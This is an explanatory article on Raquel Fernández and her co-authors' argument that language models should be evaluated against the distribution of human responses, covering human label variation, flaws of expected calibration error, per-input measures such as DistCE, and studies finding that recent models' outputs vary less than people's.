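# Raquel Fernández on human behaviour as a standard for evaluating language models

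## What does Fernández mean by comparing language models with people?

Raquel Fernández is a computational linguist at the University of Amsterdam. She studies how people use language in conversation and how well computer models reproduce it. These models include language models, which assign probabilities to the text that might follow a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Researchers often test a language model by comparing its output with a single answer they chose in advance as correct. Since 2022, Fernández and several co-authors have argued for comparing the output with what a whole population of people would say.

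Their view starts from the fact that people often respond differently to the same input without any of them making a mistake. For example, a hundred people will give different answers when asked whether a remark is offensive or how they would reply to it. A good model of language use should therefore give each possible response a probability that matches the share of people who would give it. If seventy of the hundred find the remark offensive, the model should give "offensive" a probability of about 0.7. A model that gives it 1.0 always picks the most common answer but misrepresents how the population responds.

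Two papers state the view most directly. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) expect a faithful classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to predict the uncertainty that people show on each input. For generated text, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) write in *What Comes Next?* that a generator "should capture the variability observed in humans" if it is to count as a good model of human production. Because of that condition, the standard does not apply for someone who wants one correct translation and has no interest in how translators differ.

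Fernández co-wrote both papers with Joris Baan, Wilker Aziz and Barbara Plank, and the second also with Mario Giulianelli. She has said less on her own. In the slides for a January 2024 talk, *Large language models & human language processing* (Fernández, 2024), she calls variability "an intrinsic property of human language production" and asks whether a model's distribution complies with the variability of a human population. The slides present the joint framework and thank the co-authors. In a University of Amsterdam interview, *Making digital language technologies even better* (2025), she talks about capturing how uncertain a model is and telling the user, "so that the technology can be trusted", but does not mention people as a yardstick for that uncertainty. The claim about how models ought to behave and the measures that go with it are therefore the co-authors' joint work.

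Fernández studied cognitive science and language in Barcelona, took a PhD at King's College London, and held research posts at Potsdam and Stanford before moving to Amsterdam. She is a full professor there and leads the Dialogue Modelling Group, according to the University of Amsterdam's profile page *Raquel Fernández*. She writes on her university homepage that she has been on extended leave since April 2026, working temporarily as a research scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

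### Distributions, samples and gold answers

The question "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two right answers. Merry Clayton sang on the recording of the Rolling Stones song, and Lisa Fischer sang it on tour. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) use this example, which comes from a collection of real Google searches, in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*

A language model handles the question in small steps. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token in its vocabulary it computes the probability that this token comes next, given the question *x* and whatever part of the answer is already there. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a complete answer *y* made of *n* tokens:

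P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probabilities of all possible answers to one input make up the model's predictive distribution. To produce an answer, a decoding algorithm has to choose tokens. It can search for the most probable text, or it can sample by repeatedly drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability and appending it until the answer ends. Sampling the same question ten times can produce ten different texts. Settings such as the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, change how much the texts differ, so a claim about "the model's distribution" is a claim about a model together with a way of sampling from it.

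Nobody can list every possible text, so researchers look at samples. Baan and colleagues draw ten answers to a question and call the set a belief state, which represents which answers are plausible according to the model. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the model has a mind. If six of the ten answers named Clayton and four named Fischer, one would estimate the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. But "Merry Clayton" and "It was Merry Clayton" are different strings with separate probabilities, and the probability of the answer is the total over all strings that mean the same thing. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, point out that grouping strings by meaning already takes sophisticated language understanding.

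Ordinary scoring ignores most of this. A benchmark has a gold answer for each question, which is the single label or text that counts as correct. When several annotators have labelled an input, the gold answer is often the majority choice. Suppose the gold answer here is "Merry Clayton". One model gives Clayton a probability of 0.99, and another gives Clayton 0.6 and Fischer 0.4. If both output their most probable answer, both get full marks, although only the second model's probabilities reflect the question's two readings. A third model that answers "Lisa Fischer" scores zero, even though a concert-goer would have found that answer helpful.

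Fernández and her co-authors put a distribution where the gold answer was. For tasks with a fixed set of labels it is the human judgement distribution: the share of people who would give each possible label to one particular input. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, write the requirement as

Pr(Y = k | X = x) = f(k; x) for every label k

The left side is the probability that a person gives input *x* the label *k*, and the right side is the probability that the model does. Researchers can only estimate the left side, by asking many people to label the same input and counting their answers. Free text has no labels to count, so researchers look instead at production variability, the range of things people would say or write in the same context. They compare a sample of people's responses with a sample of the model's.

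Comparing a model with people differs from measuring calibration in the usual sense, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often the events occur. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with probability 0.9, about 90 of them turn out right. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), for which they group predictions of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Calibration is a property of many predictions and assumes that each one is either right or wrong, whereas the human judgement distribution concerns one input at a time and doesn't require that assumption.

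### Two senses of "human-like"

People call a chatbot human-like because it sounds like a person. In a keynote, the computational linguist David Schlangen (2025) observed this effect, saying that exchanges with chatbots "can very much feel like conversations". He then argued that chatbots cannot really assert anything, since assertion requires personhood. A listener can judge from a single exchange whether a model sounds human.

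Fernández and her co-authors care about a different property, which is whether a model matches the distribution of human responses. A single exchange can't reveal this, because it concerns how the answers to one input vary over repeated draws. Recent models can fall far short. *CogGym*, a 2026 comparison of human and machine cognition, includes a test in which the researchers sampled models repeatedly on the same items and measured how much the responses varied. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 72% of the variability among human participants, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Google's open model Gemma 4 14%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 10%. The shortfall appeared even in models that track the average human response reasonably well. For example, if half of a group rates something 2 out of 7 and the other half rates it 6, a model that always answers 4 matches the average exactly but gives a rating that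 nobody in the group gave.

*CogGym* largely worked around the problem by prompting models to predict how people's responses would be distributed. A model may predict this well even if its own answers vary little, so it matters which of the two a study measures. Fernández and her co-authors examine the probabilities a model itself assigns, which they read directly for labels and estimate from samples for text. Chatbot training may partly explain why models' answers vary so little. Baan and colleagues describe how developers refine models after the initial training to give responses that users prefer. This goal doesn't reward models for giving each response as often as people do.

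Some studies compare variability across whole collections of text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds up the variances of 67 linguistic features in each of five registers (varieties of language such as academic writing or conversation). The models tended to vary less than people in four registers, but they varied more in the fifth, transcribed British speech. This method is a coarser version of the distributional sense, because a model could be too uniform on some prompts and too scattered on others, and the errors would partly cancel in the total. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore insist on comparing model and people separately for each input.

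The phrase can mislead readers of their paper, which uses "human-likeness" to mean perceived quality, something closer to sounding like a person. They also warn that a model may fit human statistics even when people would find none of its likely responses acceptable.

### Earlier doubts about the gold answer

The criticism of gold answers is much older than the papers from Amsterdam. Poesio and Artstein (2005), in *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, had eighteen students mark what expressions refer to in a dialogue about moving railway freight. One speaker mentions a boxcar with a bad wheel and adds that "they're gonna start fixing that at midnight". The students disagreed about whether "that" meant the wheel or the boxcar. Poesio and Artstein think it is misguided to assume that a better annotation scheme would remove such disagreement, since the sentence is ambiguous.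 In the first half of the dialogue, 15 of the 72 expressions were explicitly marked as ambiguous by at least one student, and in the second half, 8 of 76. But one student was enough for an expression to be counted, and at least sixteen agreed about the broad type of reference on 49 of the first 72, so the ambiguity was real but confined to a minority of cases.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, generalised the point from their work on medical texts, where annotators label the relation between two terms. The annotators all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses treatment. They disagreed about a sentence on using DDT, when antibiotics were in short supply, against the insects that carry typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is informative because it can indicate a vague sentence, though they admit it can also indicate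 a careless annotator. Instead of a single label, they recorded how many annotators chose each relation. The proportions settled at around fifteen annotators per sentence, a number they expect to depend on the task. They also held that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Fernández and her co-authors don't need such a broad claim. Baan and colleagues claim only that in many tasks the categories have fluid boundaries, which makes gold labels "at best an idealization".

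In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski applied the argument to textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Baan and colleagues rely on that work when they say that disagreement in a carefully collected dataset is hard to discard as noise, and in 2024 they listed it among the first to connect disagreement with uncertainty. That connection lets researchers use disagreement to test models as well as to criticise datasets, because if people's votes form a distribution, a model's distribution can be compared with it.

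The current name for the phenomenon, "human label variation", comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). It means plausible disagreement among annotators, as opposed to mistakes or carelessness. Plank traces it to disagreement, subjectivity and multiple plausible answers, and argues that it affects data, modelling and evaluation.

By then Plank was already working with Amsterdam. In October 2021 Joris Baan began a doctorate there on human uncertainty, with Fernández as primary host and Plank as host for exchange visits. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning laboratories, describes the project in *Interpretable uncertainty in NLP systems using human uncertainty*. The plan was to measure human uncertainty from several annotations of each item and find out whether models' uncertainty estimates come close to it. Baan is an author of all the joint papers named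 so far, and first author of all but one.

The older habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise persists. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues, and they object to this "ground truth" paradigm. Researchers who do accept label variation have not settled what to do with it. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) write in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* that it is unclear which training methods and metrics work best in which settings.

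### Where the variation comes from

Knowing why people's responses vary helps when using them as a standard. Baan and colleagues explained this variation in 2023 with the double triangle of language production, which extends the "triangle of reference" that Ogden and Richards drew in 1923 to relate words, thoughts and things. In the double triangle, a speaker responds to an input in three steps, and the outcome of each step can vary.

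- From the input to an inferred meaning. The input may be ambiguous, as with the singer on "Gimme Shelter" or "the fish is ready to eat". It may also be complex, or contain an error such as a misspelling.
- From the inferred meaning to an intended meaning, which is what the speaker wants to convey. A translator has little freedom here and a storyteller a great deal. Personal perspective counts too: "Should we have guns at home?" will draw different answers from people of different backgrounds.
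- From the intended meaning to the output. The same idea can come out with different synonyms, in the active or the passive, or with a slip.

The model is also a source of uncertainty. Its designers could have chosen a different architecture, training could have produced different parameter values, and the inputs it receives in use may differ from its training data.

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data or the situation, such as an ambiguous question, and is considered irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know and is considered reducible. Baan and colleagues find this division too coarse because it conflates where uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. For example, people's summaries of a text vary more when the instructions leave the length open. That variation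 is in the data, yet better instructions would reduce it. Uncertainty about a network's parameters belongs to the model, but developers can't reduce it if they keep only one set of values and no record of the alternatives. In the example of the ambiguous singer, asking the user "on the record or on tour?" can remove uncertainty that the usual scheme treats as irreducible.

They propose two dimensions in place of the two categories. One runs from data to model and the other from less to more reducible, and a source can move along the second as practitioners make different choices. Even data and model are hard to separate clearly. A spelling error is in the input, for example, but it causes far more problems for a model that reads whole words than for one that reads characters.

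The group's own papers still use the old vocabulary. Giulianelli and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the 2023 account, described production variability that same year as aleatoric and irreducible. The 2026 paper on ambiguous questions is more cautious. It refers to uncertainty in the input and uncertainty about facts, and adds that people "sometimes" call these aleatoric and epistemic.

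## Why is the majority answer a poor standard when people disagree?

Researchers usually test a classifier's probabilities by checking how often its preferred label matches the gold answer, which is generally the majority label. In 2022 Baan and colleagues showed that this test gives a bad score to a classifier that predicts exactly how people will vote. They worked with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). People often differ on such questions. When 100 annotators were told that an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom", 35 judged it correct that she is sewing, 34 judged it incorrect and 31 chose neither. The gold answer is therefore "entailment", by one vote.

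### The oracle that fails

The expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy in groups, or bins, of predictions with similar confidence. If |Bₘ| of a classifier's N predictions fall into bin Bₘ, conf(Bₘ) is the average probability of their preferred labels, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of those labels that match the gold answer:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Baan and colleagues require that a classifier count as perfectly calibrated if it gives every label the probability with which people choose it. They imagine an oracle that does this. Its preferred label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. But its confidence equals the share of people who chose the majority label, which is below 1 wherever anyone disagreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats this difference between accuracy and confidence as an error.

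Suppose people split 60/30/10 over the three labels on every item in a test, and the oracle predicts the same split. Measured against the majority label, its accuracy is 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4. A model that predicts 100/0/0 has an accuracy and confidence of 1, so its ECE is zero. The oracle could lower its ECE only by overstating how much people agree.

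Expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead developers who use it to choose a training method. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained one classifier on majority labels and another on the full distribution of 100 votes per item. The first scored better on ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but the second came closer to the human distribution on held-out items, and its uncertainty correlated better with human disagreement (0.64 against 0.49).

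### Measures for a single input

Baan and colleagues proposed three measures that use the distribution of human judgements directly. In these measures, f(x) is the classifier's distribution for input x, and π(x) is the distribution of human votes.

- **Human Entropy Calibration Error**: EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(π(x)). Here H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and largest when it is spread evenly. A negative value means that the classifier is more certain than people are.
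- **Human Ranking Calibration Score**: RankCS is the share of inputs on which the classifier and the annotators put all the labels in the same order.
- **Human Distribution Calibration Error**: DistCE(x) = ½ Σ |f(c; x) − π(c; x)|, summed over the labels c. This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no label.

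The table applies them to the 60/30/10 case. The predictions in the last two rows are invented for illustration, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

| Model's prediction | ECE | EntCE | Same order as people? | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 (oracle) | 0.4 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 100/0/0 | 0 | −0.90 | tie for second place | 0.4 |
| 30/60/10 | 0.6 | 0 | no | 0.3 |
| 40/35/25 | 0.6 | 0.18 | yes | 0.2 |

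The prediction in the third row has exactly the right amount of uncertainty but ranks the wrong label first, and the one in the fourth row ranks the labels correctly but gives them the wrong proportions. Of the three measures, only DistCE is zero for the oracle and nothing else, and the paper describes it as the strictest and most informative.

One could blame the majority label rather than ECE itself. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) do so in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, where they keep ECE but judge each prediction against the label of a randomly drawn annotator. A random annotator agrees with the oracle's preferred label 60% of the time, so the oracle's gap falls to zero, and the model that gives 100/0/0 now has a gap of 0.4.

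Their correction matters in practice. They applied temperature scaling, a common remedy that divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number before they become probabilities, in a simulation where annotators split 70/30 on one ambiguous group of points. Fitting that number to the majority labels lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised ECE against random annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%.

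A better reference therefore answers much of the 2022 criticism, but not all of it, as an example of our own (found in neither paper) shows. People split 90/10 on one two-label item and 50/50 on another, and a model gives 70/30 on both. Its average confidence is 0.7, and a random annotator agrees with it 70% of the time on average, so even the corrected ECE is zero. Yet DistCE is 0.2 on each item, because the model understates agreement on the first and overstates it on the second. These errors cancel in the bin. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular remark is contentious needs a measure for each input. Tao and colleagues accept part of this, since they report measures of distance from the annotator distribution alongside their ECE.

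### The test on ChaosNLI

The 2022 experiment used ChaosNLI, a dataset for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new judgements per item in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020). In the two parts that concern entailment, they kept only items on which just three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. Disagreement is therefore more common there than in ordinary data, and ECE would do better on a typical test set than it did in the experiment.

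Baan and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained it further on an inference dataset called SNLI and tested it on the roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI items from the same source. They got these results:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
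| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst expected calibration error (ECE) of the three. Temperature scaling removes almost four fifths of RoBERTa's ECE but only about 15% of its distance from the human distribution, even though choosing the temperature on the test set gave the method an unrealistic advantage. The two results differ because scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions on individual items but also the number of nearly perfect ones. A single temperature makes every prediction less certain, including predictions for items on which people agree. RoBERTa went from being more certain than the annotators to being less certain, with EntCE moving from about −0.26 to 0.12.

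Both scores improved in this experiment, but they can also move in opposite directions. In *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (2025), Lan, Frassinelli and Plank found that calibrating a model that answers questions about images towards accuracy moved it further from the distribution of human answers.

An average DistCE of 0.22 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good score would be. For comparison, Baan and colleagues built two artificial classifiers by drawing 20 of the 100 human votes for each item and using their proportions as predictions. These two had almost identical patterns of error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between RoBERTa's pattern and theirs was 150 to 170 times as large as the divergence between the two, and RoBERTa's largest errors on single items were much larger. The comparison slightly favours the human-based classifiers because their 20 votes are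 among the 100 used to score them, but sampling error cannot account for such a large difference.

### How many votes, and how good?

Most datasets have between one and five annotations per item, and DistCE is unreliable with so few votes. Some arithmetic, again not from the paper, shows the effect. Suppose the true split is 60/40 and a model predicts it exactly. The model's average DistCE is about 0.04 against 100 votes but about 0.17 against five, because five votes often don't match the population's split. With a single vote, DistCE has the same fault as ECE and gives the wrong model the better score. On the 60/30/10 item, the oracle would average 0.54 and the model that gives 100/0/0 would average 0.4.

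The number of votes needed per item depends on their purpose. Kohli trained classifiers on ChaosNLI with between 3 and 100 votes per item. About ten votes gave most of the achievable improvement in matching the human distribution, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures polarization between groups of annotators, puts the useful maximum at about 20 per item. Tao and colleagues needed only one vote per item to choose a good temperature, since they were estimating a single number from many items. Judging a model on a single input requires more votes.

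More votes don't help if people vote carelessly. Random clicking would also produce an almost even split, such as the one over the woman at the loom. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating disagreement from noise is difficult, and they rely on ChaosNLI's strict quality control. It is somewhat reassuring that all 100 annotators agreed on some items, which would be practically impossible if many of them had clicked at random.

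*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five annotators per item to explain their label and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Their average confidence was 4.7 when they split three to two and 5.4 when they were unanimous, so they were mostly not guessing even when they disagreed. Kohli's classifier also partly predicted which unseen items would divide people, and it could not have done this from the text if the disagreement were pure noise. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be mainly carelessness, although any single vote could still be careless.

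### Newer models

Models have become much more accurate on inference tasks since RoBERTa. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 recent models that handle both text and images. The best matched the majority on 91% of text items. The models' average distances from the human distribution, computed in the same way as DistCE, ranged from 0.19 to 0.34. When the researchers replaced the first sentence with the photograph it described, the distances rose to between 0.39 and 0.56. These figures aren't directly comparable with RoBERTa's, because the items differ and each has only five votes. But the models' uncertainty was only weakly related to human disagreement, and models with the same accuracy could have different distances. Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3.5-4B both matched the majority on 54.8% of the image items, with distances of 0.46 and 0.41.

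Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven such models on ChaosNLI and found that reasoning usually brought their probabilities closer to the human distribution, even in some cases where accuracy fell. To find out why, they gave each model reasoning that other models had written. On one part of the dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the choice of model explained 83% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The reasoning text determined the top answer, while the probabilities of the other answers depended mostly on the model.

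How a model is trained also affects how well it predicts disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate what share of annotators would choose a label. They compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with models trained on human preferences. On items where people were strongly divided, the models trained to reason did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Small classifiers trained on thousands of human labels often beat the best large models. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, likewise found that training RoBERTa on the spread of human labels improved its match to human variation in judgements about moral values.

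Asking several models instead of one doesn't remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports how a panel of nine language models voted on ChaosNLI. The average distance between the panel and people was 0.19 on the third of items with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on the third with the most. Nine votes give a less precise estimate of a population's views when people disagree more, so part of this rise would appear even with nine human judges. The paper attributes the pattern to the models making correlated errors and converging on one label.

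### Disagreement or likely error?

If a classifier gives each of three labels a probability of one third, this could mean that people would split evenly or that the classifier is likely to be wrong. In a 2024 position paper, Baan and colleagues pointed out that researchers read the same distribution in both ways, often without noticing. A common explanation of calibration says that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but the "event" may be an annotator choosing the label or the model getting the answer right.

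The authors want systems to represent both human variation and the model's own uncertainty, but they hold that the predictive distribution should represent human variation because of how classifiers are trained. Training searches for parameter values that make the observed labels probable given each input. It normally produces one set of values, with no record of how uncertain they are. The resulting distribution therefore describes labels and isn't designed to express the chance that the model is mistaken. This argument shows only that the distribution is suited to representing human variation. It may not do so well in practice, since most training data contains only one label per item.

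Baan and colleagues connect uncertainty about error with trustworthiness, because a system should be able to signal when it is likely to be wrong. For this they recommend separate tools:

- Developers can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The first model's probabilities can be one of its inputs, next to properties of the text.
- They can keep several plausible sets of parameters, for instance by training an ensemble of models, and check how far the predictions differ.
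- They can measure how far a new input lies from the training data.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this separation in question answering. Six common uncertainty scores predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256, the total, or with 21, the level after which the game stops getting harder. The model's answer to this question was acceptable, but an error predictor based on how much its sampled answers differed in meaning estimated a 74% chance of error. When the researchers added an estimate of ambiguity, the predicted chance fell to almost zero.

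Across a whole dataset of ambiguous questions, the gain was smaller. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the same kind of predictor improved from 0.42 to 0.51 for one model, and a predictor that combined all six scores improved from 0.56 to 0.57. The method is also limited because ambiguity is hard to detect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that disagreement within an ensemble is guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when the question is unambiguous. This complicates the 2024 proposal, which recommends ensembles among other tools and needs them most for ambiguous questions.

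Baan and colleagues treat uncertainty about human labels as a matter of fairness. If a model reports only the majority label, its users can't tell that many people disagree. But a distribution over the whole population can also hide differences between groups. If 90% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size find a remark offensive, a model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 has a DistCE of zero but describes neither group.

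Both papers concede that assuming a single human distribution is a simplification, and they ask researchers to record how they recruited annotators and what backgrounds those people have. Some researchers now go further and model individual annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a recurring competition on learning from disagreement, whose organisers stopped scoring systems against majority labels altogether and added a task in which systems predict how each annotator will label an item. This helps to reveal groups among the annotators, but it leaves open whose judgement a system should follow when it has to act.

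The spread of opinion doesn't matter when a question has one correct answer. A sonnet has 14 lines, and if a third of annotators said 12, a model with a low DistCE would reproduce their mistake. The 2022 criticism of ECE doesn't apply to such questions, because it concerns only tasks on which people can disagree without being wrong. The 2024 paper also allows for datasets whose designers tell annotators to apply one consistent interpretation. By definition, these datasets leave no room for legitimate variation, so developers can safely train a model's probabilities to indicate how likely it is to be correct.

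## How can generated text be compared with the range of things people say?

A hundred replies to "How is your day?" may all be different sentences, so a measure like DistCE has no shares of votes to compare. In 2023, Giulianelli and colleagues proposed taking pairs of responses to the same input and measuring the distance between the two texts. They then check whether a model's responses differ from each other, and from people's, as much as people's responses differ from one another.

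The replies differ both in what people want to say and in how they say it. Nobody can list every possible reply, so summary figures such as entropy cannot be calculated. The method therefore uses only samples of replies from people and the model.

### Three distances and three comparisons

The method uses a function k that takes two texts and returns a number from 0 to 1. The paper has three such functions:

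- **Lexical distance** is the share of words in the two texts that have no match in the other text. It also works with sequences of two or three words.
- **Syntactic distance** is the same calculation on parts of speech. "The dog barked" and "A child slept" have a distance of zero, since both consist of a determiner, a noun and a verb.
- **Semantic distance** compares meanings. A separate neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the distance depends on the angle between the two lists.

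Let Y be a random human response to input x, and Ŷ a random response from the model. There are three kinds of pair to compare:

- human variability, H(x) = k(Y, Y), the distance between two human responses
- self-variability, M(x) = k(Ŷ, Ŷ), the distance between two of the model's responses
- cross-variability, C(x) = k(Ŷ, Y), the distance between a model's response and a human one

Each of these varies with the pair drawn, so it has a distribution. A model fits the human data if M(x) and C(x) are both distributed like H(x). Its texts should therefore differ from human texts about as much as human texts differ from each other, whereas ordinary scoring rewards a text for being as close as possible to a reference.

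An invented example shows why the method needs to compare a model's replies both with each other and with people's replies. Suppose people asked "How is your day?" say "Good, thank you", "Good but busy" or "Good so far" equally often. Two people chosen at random give the same reply a third of the time, with a lexical distance of 0. Otherwise their replies share only the word "Good", so four of the six words have no match and the distance is 0.67. The average is 0.44. A model that answers "Paris is sunny", "Paris has museums" or "Paris seems expensive" equally often has the same average distance between its own replies, but they share no words with people's replies. Another model that always answers "Good, thank you" has an average distance of 0.44 from people's replies, but its own replies never vary.

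| | Average self-variability | Average cross-variability |
|---|---|---|
| Human level to match | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Model that talks about Paris | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Model with a single reply | 0 | 0.44 |

Both measures are needed. The model that talks about Paris would pass a test of self-variability alone, because its answers vary exactly as much as people's do, and the model that repeats itself would pass if only cross-variability were tested.

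### Four tasks in 2023

Giulianelli and colleagues needed datasets with several human responses per input, which are rare. They found four, all with English inputs, and compared up to ten human responses per input (five for dialogue) with ten samples from a model.

| Task | Human responses | Model | Model's self-variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German | 500 sentences, 10 translations each | OpusMT | far too low |
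| Text simplification | 2,000 sentences, 10 versions each | Flan-T5-large | somewhat too low |
| Storytelling | 759 prompts from Reddit, at least 5 stories each | GPT-2 large | moderately too high |
| Dialogue | 1,028 short conversations, 5 replies each | DialoGPT | moderately too high |

People's wording varied little when they had to preserve the content of a text, and most in dialogue. The models varied less than people in the constrained tasks and more in the open ones.

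Fernández illustrated both errors in her January 2024 talk. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six different ways, including "zurückhaltend reagiert" and "mit Vorsicht reagiert". All ten of the model's translations contained "vorsichtig reagiert". In the dialogue example, someone has to take a business call, and people give short replies such as "Sure! Go ahead." The model mostly produced long statements, such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend".

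Too much variety was therefore often a sign of bad replies, but it could also reflect missing context. One Reddit prompt asked for entries in a fictional history book, all set in the same world. The human writers could read each other's entries and wrote fairly similar stories. GPT-2 could not read them, and its stories differed much more from one another.

To judge how serious the mismatch was, the researchers split the human responses into two groups and compared them. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values has to shift to turn into the other. The models' cross-variability was on average less than 0.1 away from human variability, which was larger than the gap between the two human groups but in the same range. The dialogue data had too few replies for this control.

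The team tried decoding with temperature scaling and with three methods that exclude some tokens before each draw. Most settings gave results close to those of plain sampling, which matched people best in every task except dialogue.

Fernández concluded in the talk that language models approximate human production variability "relatively well". That is fair for the averages, but models could be far off on individual inputs such as the business call. *Predict the Next Word* (2024), also from Amsterdam, compared models with people who had each supplied the next word of a text. This word-level test needs no distance function, because single words either match or don't. The results were less favourable, with GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all matching the human distribution rather poorly.

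The talk also used the models' samples to estimate how surprising an utterance is. If the samples resemble what people might say, an utterance far from all of them should surprise a listener. Fernández and her co-authors call this distance the utterance's information value. Information value predicted how acceptable people found replies in dialogue substantially better than surprisal, the standard measure based on a text's probability. It also improved predictions of reading times when added to surprisal. These results are indirect evidence that the samples capture something about human expectations.

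The human data also have problems. In the dialogue dataset, two or three annotators wrote all five replies to each conversation, and they may have deliberately made their own replies different from one another. If so, the data overstate people's natural variety, and DialoGPT exceeded that variety by more than the study found. Using independent annotators may understate it, because the same easy answer occurs to all of them. The study also doesn't separate the variation within one person from the variation between people, although its tools could do so.

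In one conversation that ends with a marriage proposal, the distances matched well, but one of the model's replies was "If you want to have a hug?" The authors therefore describe their distances as statistical probes and suggest replacing them with other measures, such as toxicity, when an application needs them.

### Newer models vary too little

All four models are now obsolete, and the finding about open-ended tasks has reversed. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on prompts that invite many answers. The models' answers were significantly less diverse than those of human writers, and larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), asking for variety reduced the overlap in wording between texts by GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash by about a third, but the overlap was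 still 66% higher than between texts written by people.

Changing the decoding settings can't always restore the variety found in human responses. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared models' word associations with those of 100 people, whose average variability score was 38.4. At a high temperature of 2, Mistral reached 33.8 and Llama 27.5, but Qwen only 2.6. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) explains why: if a model puts nearly all its probability on one response, sampling will keep returning that response.

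Many researchers blame post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measured how much probability models assigned to each participant's actual responses. Base models nearly always predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

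Binz and colleagues found that models' most probable answers matched people's choices less often after post-training, so post-training did more than make the same answers more probable. Its effect depends on what developers train for. Centaur, a model that researchers trained further on human responses, came closer to people's behaviour, even on experiments it had not seen.

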